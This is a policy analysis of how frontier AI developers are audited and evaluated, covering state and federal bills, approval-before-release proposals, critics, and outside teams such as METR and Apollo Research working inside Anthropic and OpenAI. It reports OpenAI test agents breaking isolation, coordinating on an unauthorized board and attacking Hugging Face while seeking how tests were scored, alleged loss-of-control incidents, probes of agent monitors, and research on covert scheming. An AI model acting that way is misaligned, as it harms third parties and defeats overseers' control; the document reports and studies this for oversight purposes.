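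California started by regulating the auditors, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains how they fit together. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells AI audits that assess compliance with California law to register with the state. Registered auditors may not check their own earlier work, and must keep their reports for at least ten years. Nobody may work on an audit if they were responsible for its subject at the developer in the past 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations", which the state must begin certifying by January 2028. An executive order later brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

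Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. The main incentive to do so is that an audited developer may find it easier to defend itself in court if its AI causes harm.

The same executive order convened four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. A state agency consulted them and in November published recommendations that go much further. The state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It would license the verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or lacked expertise. The state should also consider assigning evaluators to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch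 to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. No financial regulator assigns auditors to American listed companies. The verification organisations would send the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

The recommendations have no legal force. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January. If California adopts the recommendations, its system will be closer to bank examination than to financial auditing in that the developer may no longer choose who examines it.

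The federal FRONTIER Act has two tiers of developer. According to PolicyRisk, a developer is "large" if, over the past 36 months, it has earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The thresholds for "very large" are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Very large developers would also need continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, to judge whether the framework, if followed as written, would keep catastrophic risk acceptable.

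The second tier addresses the Silicon Valley Bank problem. A financial auditor who thinks GAAP is too lenient still has to apply it, but these verifiers could find that the framework a developer followed was inadequate. They would need a great deal of judgement, and two competent firms might disagree about the same company.

| | Who may audit | Against what | Who approves the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
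| Illinois SB 315 | An independent third party with technical expertise | The law and the developer's own framework | The developer chooses, within the law's rules on competence and conflicts |
| California AB 1405 | A registered auditor | California law | The auditor registers with the state |
| California SB 813 | A verification organisation, if the developer wants one | Safety and risk | The state certifies it |
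| California's recommendations | A licensed verification organisation | Standards set by the state | The state licenses it and might assign it |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | An independent auditor | The developer's own framework | The developer chooses |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | A licensed verification organisation | Whether the framework is adequate | The Commerce Department licenses it, and the developer chooses |

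A licensing system could leave developers with too few verifiers to choose from. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer amuse compares this to a city that requires bridge inspections but licenses only three firms to do them. The shortage could keep a new company out of the market as effectively as a ban. The objection has some merit, since only a few dozen AI evaluators exist, but the bill's licensed tier applies only to companies rich enough to wait or pay. The bill would also require a yearly review of the market for verifiers by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

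Congressman Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models itself, because he thinks private audits are not enough. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have little time left to persuade him. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one of them, Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the bill could become part of a package ready for a vote in December. The bill would replace the frontier safety laws of Illinois, California and New York. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill lapses if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, and that its supporters will then have to start again with the Democratic majorities that voters elected in both chambers in November.

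## The case for another model, or for none

Bank examiners and financial auditors check a company for as long as it operates, whereas a regulator must approve a new aircraft or medicine before anyone may sell it. Some people think powerful AI models should need the same kind of approval. Other critics variously reject private evaluators, compulsory oversight of any kind, or any inspection that lets development continue.

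### Approval before release

Amodei argued for approval in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, three months before he promised to admit embedded evaluators. He compared frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if they are badly designed or operated. His template was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A government agency, or a private body authorised by the government, would test every model above a training-compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the risks were unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the release.

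Until then Amodei had asked mainly for transparency laws, because he thought nobody knew enough to write good safety requirements. He still worries about rigid requirements. He writes that if a company fixes its list in advance, the unimportant items can take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks are left out.

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, points out that the American government already blocks models but has no procedure for doing so. On 12 June 2026, it used an export control directive to cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, after another company had found a way around the model's safeguards. It later lifted the restrictions without saying what had changed. The government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently, though Sexton considers it similarly capable. Under a statutory review, every company would at least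 face the same questions.

Aviation regulators have a detailed standard to apply. One FAA requirement covers catastrophic failures, meaning those that would probably bring the aircraft down. The manufacturer has to show that each is "extremely improbable", which the agency's guidance puts at roughly one in a billion per flight hour. No test programme can fly a billion hours, so engineers calculate the figure from the parts. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

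1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion.

This works because engineers know how often the parts fail and can keep the two systems separate. A trained model has no list of parts with known failure rates. A developer could try the same calculation on the safeguards around the model, such as a filter and a monitor, but a trick that gets an attacker past one may well work on the other.

The calculation can mislead even in aviation. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. The aircraft had a system that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation within seconds and correct it. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

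### Certifying a product and supervising a company

An aircraft certificate applies to a design. The manufacturer can build a thousand copies but needs approval to change the design. A frontier model is harder to certify this way, because the same model may be harmless as a chatbot and dangerous as an agent with internet access. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore argues that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Aviation regulators do some of both. The FAA certifies designs, but it also certifies factories and airlines and sends inspectors to see how they work.

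A bigger difficulty is that approval before release, like the final tests that Apollo Research distrusts, would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the month before the attack, acknowledges that evaluations triggered by deployment may not give governments enough information. It recommends adding periodic outside assessments that cover how developers use and monitor highly capable models internally.

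Supporters of approval have a good answer in the rules for medicines, which apply long before a drug goes on sale. An American drug company that wants to try a new compound on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results, then wait 30 days, during which the FDA can stop the trial. The first trials usually involve a few dozen people, and later ones hundreds or thousands. An AI developer could similarly need permission before its staff use a new model, again before agents based on it get internet access, and again before release. Amodei's November outline moves in this direction, since it would require a risk assessment before training or internal use. But a regulator that had to approve each of these steps would need something very like embedded evaluators to know what was happening inside the company from week to week.

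### What happens when the reviewer is late

The main bills and blueprints for mandatory review would let a developer release a model if the government missed its review deadline, a weakness that American drug law once shared. Congressman Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible extension of 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

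OpenAI's blueprint has the same exception. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate the most capable models before release. It is also weaker because CAISI could only recommend changes. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that such a requirement constrains companies only to the extent that CAISI can keep up. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants it to be at least $100 million a year.

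Before 1962, an American drug company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected or extended the period. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, most of them in countries that had allowed it. Congress then abolished automatic approval, so a drug now stays off the market until the FDA has made a decision.

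Under a rule like that, AI developers and their customers would have to wait whenever the agency was overloaded. Sexton warns that the FDA can take years to act, while developers release new frontier models every few months. He also worries that a White House with authority over releases could use that authority for reasons other than safety. Still, if a mandatory review lapses when the reviewer runs out of time, it protects the public least when several powerful models arrive at once.

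### The charge of false reassurance

Critics of the White House Accord fear instead that a company can admit a private evaluator, appear supervised, and still write its own rules. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of generative AI, described the Accord as an agreement not to be regulated, with a request for trust attached. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* also quotes the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky, who noted that the document doesn't define terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" or offer any way to measure them. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms companies, had written before the Accord that "Power does not regulate itself" in *The empty national AI policy framework*. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies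 remain free to decide how far their own oversight extends.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power described how auditors tend to check an organisation's system for controlling something when the thing itself is hard to judge directly. The organisation then arranges its work so that it is easy to audit. The public feels reassured but may know little more about the quality of the work itself. The Accord's auditor, who assesses whether a company's controls operate as intended, could easily have the same effect.

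People can die when inspectors miss hazards. In August 2012, inspectors for a private certification company approved the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under an international standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many trapped by locked doors and barred windows.

A milder case has already occurred in AI. In 2021, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, publicised an outside audit as evidence that its assessments were fair. Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, pointed out that the audit had covered only a narrow part of what the company sold. A frontier developer could similarly advertise that it had passed an audit without saying that it was a level-one audit.

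Some of these critics conclude that the government should do the checking. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The Institute for Security and Technology says there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, is more open to private evaluators, but thinks they "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A CDT paper she co-wrote notes that most industry proposals focus on catastrophic risks, so they may miss harms to civil rights.

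Voluntary promises have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives the public, and it can compare the company's conduct with its public promises. Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer* made this argument about earlier pledges by seven companies in 2023. The FTC is now investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over how they disclose incidents and contain their agents, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. But this kind of enforcement gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because specific ones are easier to break. The Accord, as AI Central notes, uses the word "should" throughout.

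At a G7 summit, AI executives offered to develop common standards with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer, provided that government and civil society help write the standards and that someone can enforce them.

The critics are right that an evaluator without legal backing cannot make a company change. Their case for having only public evaluators is weaker, since the FAA is a public agency and still approved the 737 MAX. Private evaluators can also expose poor oversight instead of hiding it. SecureBio publicly disclosed that it had only four days with Astra, and critics of the current system can now cite that.

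### Innovation, competition and China

The Trump administration opposes compulsory review. The president's order of 2 June 2026 created the voluntary government review and ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser but kept his influence, got the review period shortened to 30 days. Companies reportedly feared that a longer period would delay products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own tests, according to The Washington Times (2026). Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for less regulation, thinks even the voluntary order may give the government too large a role, because officials would help select "trusted partners".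 CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* quotes him crediting innovation, rather than precautionary rules, for America's lead.

Drug regulation provides some evidence that approval slows innovation. The 1962 law also required companies to prove that a new drug worked. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Other economists attributed part of the fall to other causes. Peltzman mainly criticized the requirement to prove effectiveness, whereas Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under an older power to review safety. The proposals for AI would require only a judgment of whether a model is too dangerous, so they should slow innovation less than full drug approval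 does.

Estimates of the cost of AI regulation are much rougher. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says that replacing state AI laws with a single federal standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The figure also measures the cost of having many state laws, not the cost of placing an inspector inside five companies.

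The objection about competition has support outside the industry. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that policies such as licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that a flaw in one company's model could affect everyone who depended on it. They would rather strengthen the defences of hospitals, banks and other likely targets. AI Central suspects that the Accord's signatories are writing rules that they already meet and smaller competitors don't. It reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has also called the companies' safety campaign an attempt to lock out competitors.

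Trump makes nearly the opposite argument. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that on 14 September he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". But the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can protect them from new competitors. The same law is unlikely to both bankrupt the leading AI companies and protect them.

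One remedy is to exempt smaller companies. Anthropic's proposal would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But Anthropic expects the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall, and wants to review the limits every year. Regulators would eventually have to extend the rules to smaller companies or leave some dangerous models unchecked, so the exemption only postpones the problem of competition.

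The argument about China is the easiest to overstate. In December 2025, Trump said that China would "easily catch us" if companies had to follow 50 different sets of state rules, according to Security Management's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order, Attempting to Penalize States' Regulatory Efforts*. But China has required most public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the government since 2023. That review is largely about political content, but it has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing competitive models. China's government also doesn't seem to see American restraint as an advantage for China. The state-run Global Times, quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto, attacked Amodei's call for a slowdown as a way to hold back Chinese AI.

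Delay is a real drawback of requiring approval before release, and it gets worse with each month that a review takes. It is a much weaker objection to examiners and auditors, who do most of their work while the company keeps operating, just as a bank keeps lending while an examiner reads its files.

### Stopping first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that inspection would come too late however it worked. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues roughly as follows:

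1. Developers do not design a model's aims. They adjust billions of numbers until the model produces the answers they want, and nobody can yet read from those numbers what it will pursue.
2. A model can behave well during training for reasons that no longer hold once it is far more capable and has options it never had before.
3. If a system much more capable than people turned out to have the wrong aims, it could prevent anyone from correcting it. Developers would have no second attempt.

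Aviation rules improved because investigators could study each crash and engineers could change the next aircraft. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would not be possible with superintelligence. They also point out that nuclear engineers understood the physics of their reactors far better than AI developers understand their models, and Chernobyl still exploded. On this view, an inspector in an AI company would have nothing to compare the company's practices with, because nobody has shown that a superintelligent system can be run safely.

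The institute's draft international agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Anthropic's proposed rules would only start to apply at ten times that size. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, is less strict. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar announced plans in September 2026 for a permanent ban. According to WLRN, a summary of their bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance". That definition could become hard to apply as models overtake people at some tasks and not others.

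Amodei accepts part of this argument. He concedes in his June essay that the most powerful systems may soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and that they would then need harsher rules, but he doesn't want to write those rules yet. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody can tell in advance which model will be the first too powerful to control.

The main disagreement is whether safety methods carry over from one generation of models to the next. If they do, inspecting today's models helps people learn how to handle their successors, and stopping now would end some of that learning. If they don't, a series of good inspections could persuade people to build a system that kills them. Nobody has evidence that settles this for models far beyond today's. This uncertainty is a strong reason to slow down and require more evidence at each step as models become more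 capable, but it does not show at which step to stop.

### Which objections are to the comparisons themselves

Critics who want a public regulator mostly accept the comparisons but reject voluntary oversight. Bank examiners and resident inspectors are public officials with legal powers, and even private financial auditors work under a public regulator. The Trump administration, by contrast, accepts outside auditors as long as companies volunteer for them, which leaves out the legal duty that all three regimes depend on. Supporters of approval before release reject the comparisons only in part. They would add a decision on whether each model can be released, and would probably still need people inside the company to inform it. Those who want to halt development first reject all three regimes as ways to make superintelligence safe, but they would still need something like the IAEA's safeguards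 inspectors to check that nobody was breaking the ban.

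## The first outside teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, several outside teams worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of their members came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the nonprofit that Amodei had named as an example of an embedded evaluator. None of the teams had a legal right to be there, and their terms varied widely, even between two METR teams at the same company.

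### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another safety nonprofit investigate. According to Mother Jones, they had two days on site at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

METR published the results on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed aimed more at learning how the test was scored than at stealing the answers.

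Three people could not read all of this in six days. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, added that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A simple program can count messages reliably, but deciding why an agent attacked something takes judgement, so the findings about why agents attacked are less certain than the numbers.

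### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

When METR published its Hugging Face findings, it was already investigating how much AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's models. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, was at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary of the results. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models.

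Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data and helped to analyse it. A financial auditor also works from figures the client has prepared, but can ask the client's bank to confirm the balance, whereas nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the scores of a model that only Anthropic had.

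The main measure was an index that combines the results of many tests into a single score. Anthropic had adapted it from one by the research organisation Epoch AI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate also depends on the method, ranging across METR's alternative analyses from 1.1, which would mean that little had changed, to 2.9. It is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

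METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's pace without that help would have been

1 + 20% × (2 − 1) = 1.2 times the old pace.

Employees reported a much larger effect. Those using the most capable internal model said that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. People may exaggerate in informal polls, but a figure of 12 is compatible with a doubling for the whole company. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the total time falls to

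45% + 55% ÷ 12 ≈ 50% of what it was.

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. According to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. A team that left after six days would probably have published one of the earlier views.

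### What the public version had left out

The same access let METR compare two versions of a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

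Anthropic's public wording was defensible because the company thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

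The difference matters because Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. This is the best evidence so far for letting outsiders in, because testing a finished model would not have revealed the private estimate.

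### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the report's findings depended on it, so it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The removed material included estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved and details of possible bottlenecks.

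Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's conclusions harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he justified them by saying that the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR.

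That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a government official who is bound to secrecy. A bank examiner would have read the whole report. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would be a clumsy way to get the kind of information that banks give the OCC every day.

Anthropic also narrowed the investigation midway. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached a conclusion. This may be a worse limit than the redactions, because METR could at least form a view on the evidence it saw but could not publish. METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's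 work.

### Six people with desks at Anthropic

On 15 October, during that investigation, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement. Six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA. They can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may redact only limited material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how it designs its models.

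On paper, these terms are much better than those for the November report, which let Anthropic remove anything that was not already public. McCandlish described the two projects as separate, so the heavy redactions in November do not show how Anthropic will treat the embedded team. But the terms that Charnock and colleagues describe also let the company remove commercially sensitive details, and commercial sensitivity was one of McCandlish's two reasons for the November redactions. A developer could call almost anything about how it trains a model commercially sensitive, so METR's freedom to publish will depend on how narrowly Anthropic interprets that phrase.

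There was little to judge by in the first weeks. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no report that METR describes as the embedded team's work.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators with employee-like access. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems, which could include source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. The assignments themselves, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, are fairly specific:

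- Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether tests or internal use have revealed any such attempts, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind them.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It can set its own priorities within that run.
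- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI uses late in training. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. The two organisations intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with broader access.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems. It will also publish some of what it learns.

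Apollo Research has described its publication terms in the most detail. It will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

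The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Financial auditors also ask managers to confirm important statements in writing. When managers refuse, the auditors normally cannot give a clean opinion, which creates a problem for the company with the SEC, whereas OpenAI would face only some embarrassment for refusing.

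METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle to a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's internal agents, but they have not yet agreed on its scope. In a similar earlier exercise, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to defeat those systems and found a number of new vulnerabilities, as METR reported in October. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

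### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' reply

OpenAI says it developed its procedures with input from the assessors, to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. It points out that embedded assessments have no standard form yet, and presents the agreements as a first phase. It also argues that some investigations need sustained work on site, while others can rely on released models or public documents. The agreement with Apollo Research lets OpenAI withhold information because of technical difficulties, security risks or the need to protect intellectual property.

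The worry about security is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available AI models from it earlier in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds the secrets of several AI developers is attractive to thieves, and each new evaluator adds another target.

The critics reply that OpenAI has restricted much more than security requires. Mowshowitz says the evaluators have less than employee-like access because the projects are short, they cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assignments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluation team.

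Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised more, so Balesni asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three have a grievance against the company, but they worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and know how OpenAI handles outsiders.

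OpenAI concedes part of the criticism in a footnote to its announcement, which acknowledges that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face incident as an example. That request looks more pressing since California sued OpenAI in the same week. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. A study of one training run may not cover most of those incidents.

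Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Encode, calls METR's assignment extremely narrow but considers the four collaborations reasonable if better ones follow. That seems fair to the evaluators, who will probably learn something useful, but the collaborations still fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI's reasons justify strict rules on how evaluators handle secrets, such as letting them read source code only on company machines, but they don't justify letting the company choose which employees an evaluator can interview. Anthropic has similar secrets to protect and has still promised METR nearly the same access as its own risk staff.

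OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. This is probably true, because the Accord calls for an external auditor or evaluator and contains nothing about employee-like access.

### Other developers

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not appear to have announced comparable teams by early December. Google, Meta and xAI signed the Accord and so have until 31 December to hire an external auditor, who could meet its terms without working on site. METR's *Featured Research* lists xAI among the companies that have given METR access and free use of their models, but this is much less than hosting an embedded team.

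METR had also tried assessing several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* described the industry as a whole, and the companies had no right to approve that description. However, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers could learn little about which one handled the risks worst. A reader's comment on the report points to a footnote in which METR acknowledged that a company could leave the process silently at any time.

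### How the teams compare with the older professions

| | Legal right of entry | Who sets the scope | Staff | Tenure | Who reads the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards inspector | Yes, under the state's agreement | The agreement and the IAEA | A few hundred for over 1,300 locations | Repeated visits, about 11 days a year per location on average | The state and the IAEA's board; the public gets a summary |
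| Bank examiner at a large bank | Yes, by statute | The agency | Dozens at the largest banks | Permanent team; the lead examiner moves after five years at most | The bank and the agency; the public sees formal orders |
| Financial auditor | None of its own, but a listed company must hire one | Auditing standards and the law | Dozens, or hundreds for a global company | Often decades for the firm, five years for the lead partner | The audit committee; investors see the opinion |
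| Hugging Face investigators | None | An arrangement with OpenAI | Three | Six days on site | The public and OpenAI |
| METR's study of Anthropic's pace | None | Agreed in advance; Anthropic dropped one part | About two and a half full-time | 11 weeks | Anthropic in full; the public after heavy redaction |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | None | An agreement covering risks, incidents and safety practices | Six | Since October 2026 | Anthropic; the public after limited redaction |
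| OpenAI's four assessors | None | A separate agreement with each | Six from Apollo Research | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research | OpenAI; the public sees part |

METR's embedded team most resembles bank examiners or the resident inspectors at a nuclear plant. It works on site, can follow a problem over time and looks at safety practices across the whole company. But it works under a contract and isn't backed by an agency that could order Anthropic to fix what it finds.

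Assessments under OpenAI's agreements are closer to routine safeguards inspections, which are also limited to places agreed in advance. States can reject individual inspectors, so OpenAI's approval of team members has a precedent. But the IAEA can report a state's obstruction to its board, whereas OpenAI's assessors can only complain in public.

METR's study of Anthropic's pace was mostly audit work, because it compared the company's public claim with its internal records. Financial auditors don't publish their evidence either. Investors accept an auditor's opinion without seeing the working papers partly because the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) can inspect them. No such body can read METR's full 100-page report, which causes much of the frustration over the redactions. Letting a small accredited group read it could reduce that frustration without revealing useful details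 to competitors.

The Hugging Face investigation has no good match in the table. It was an accident investigation. At a nuclear plant, a special team from the NRC would do that work, and the operator could not limit the team to two days or decide whether it could return.

### Whether six people are enough

METR's six-person team is not especially small relative to the number of people Anthropic employs. If Anthropic had 6,000 employees, the team would have one person for every 1,000. In 2012, the OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, which employed roughly 260,000 people, or one examiner for every 4,000.

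The bigger difficulty is that AI agents now do much of a developer's work, and they produce records far faster than people do. Suppose that an evaluator needed one minute for each of the 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face case. Reading them all would take

70,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,170 hours, or 146 eight-hour days.

Six people would need about five weeks to do the reading for a single incident, if they did nothing else. So they will have to read samples or let AI do most of the reading, with the errors that Greenblatt described. Another problem with using AI is that a developer's own models may be helping to check the developer, since METR used its free access from Anthropic mostly for data analysis.

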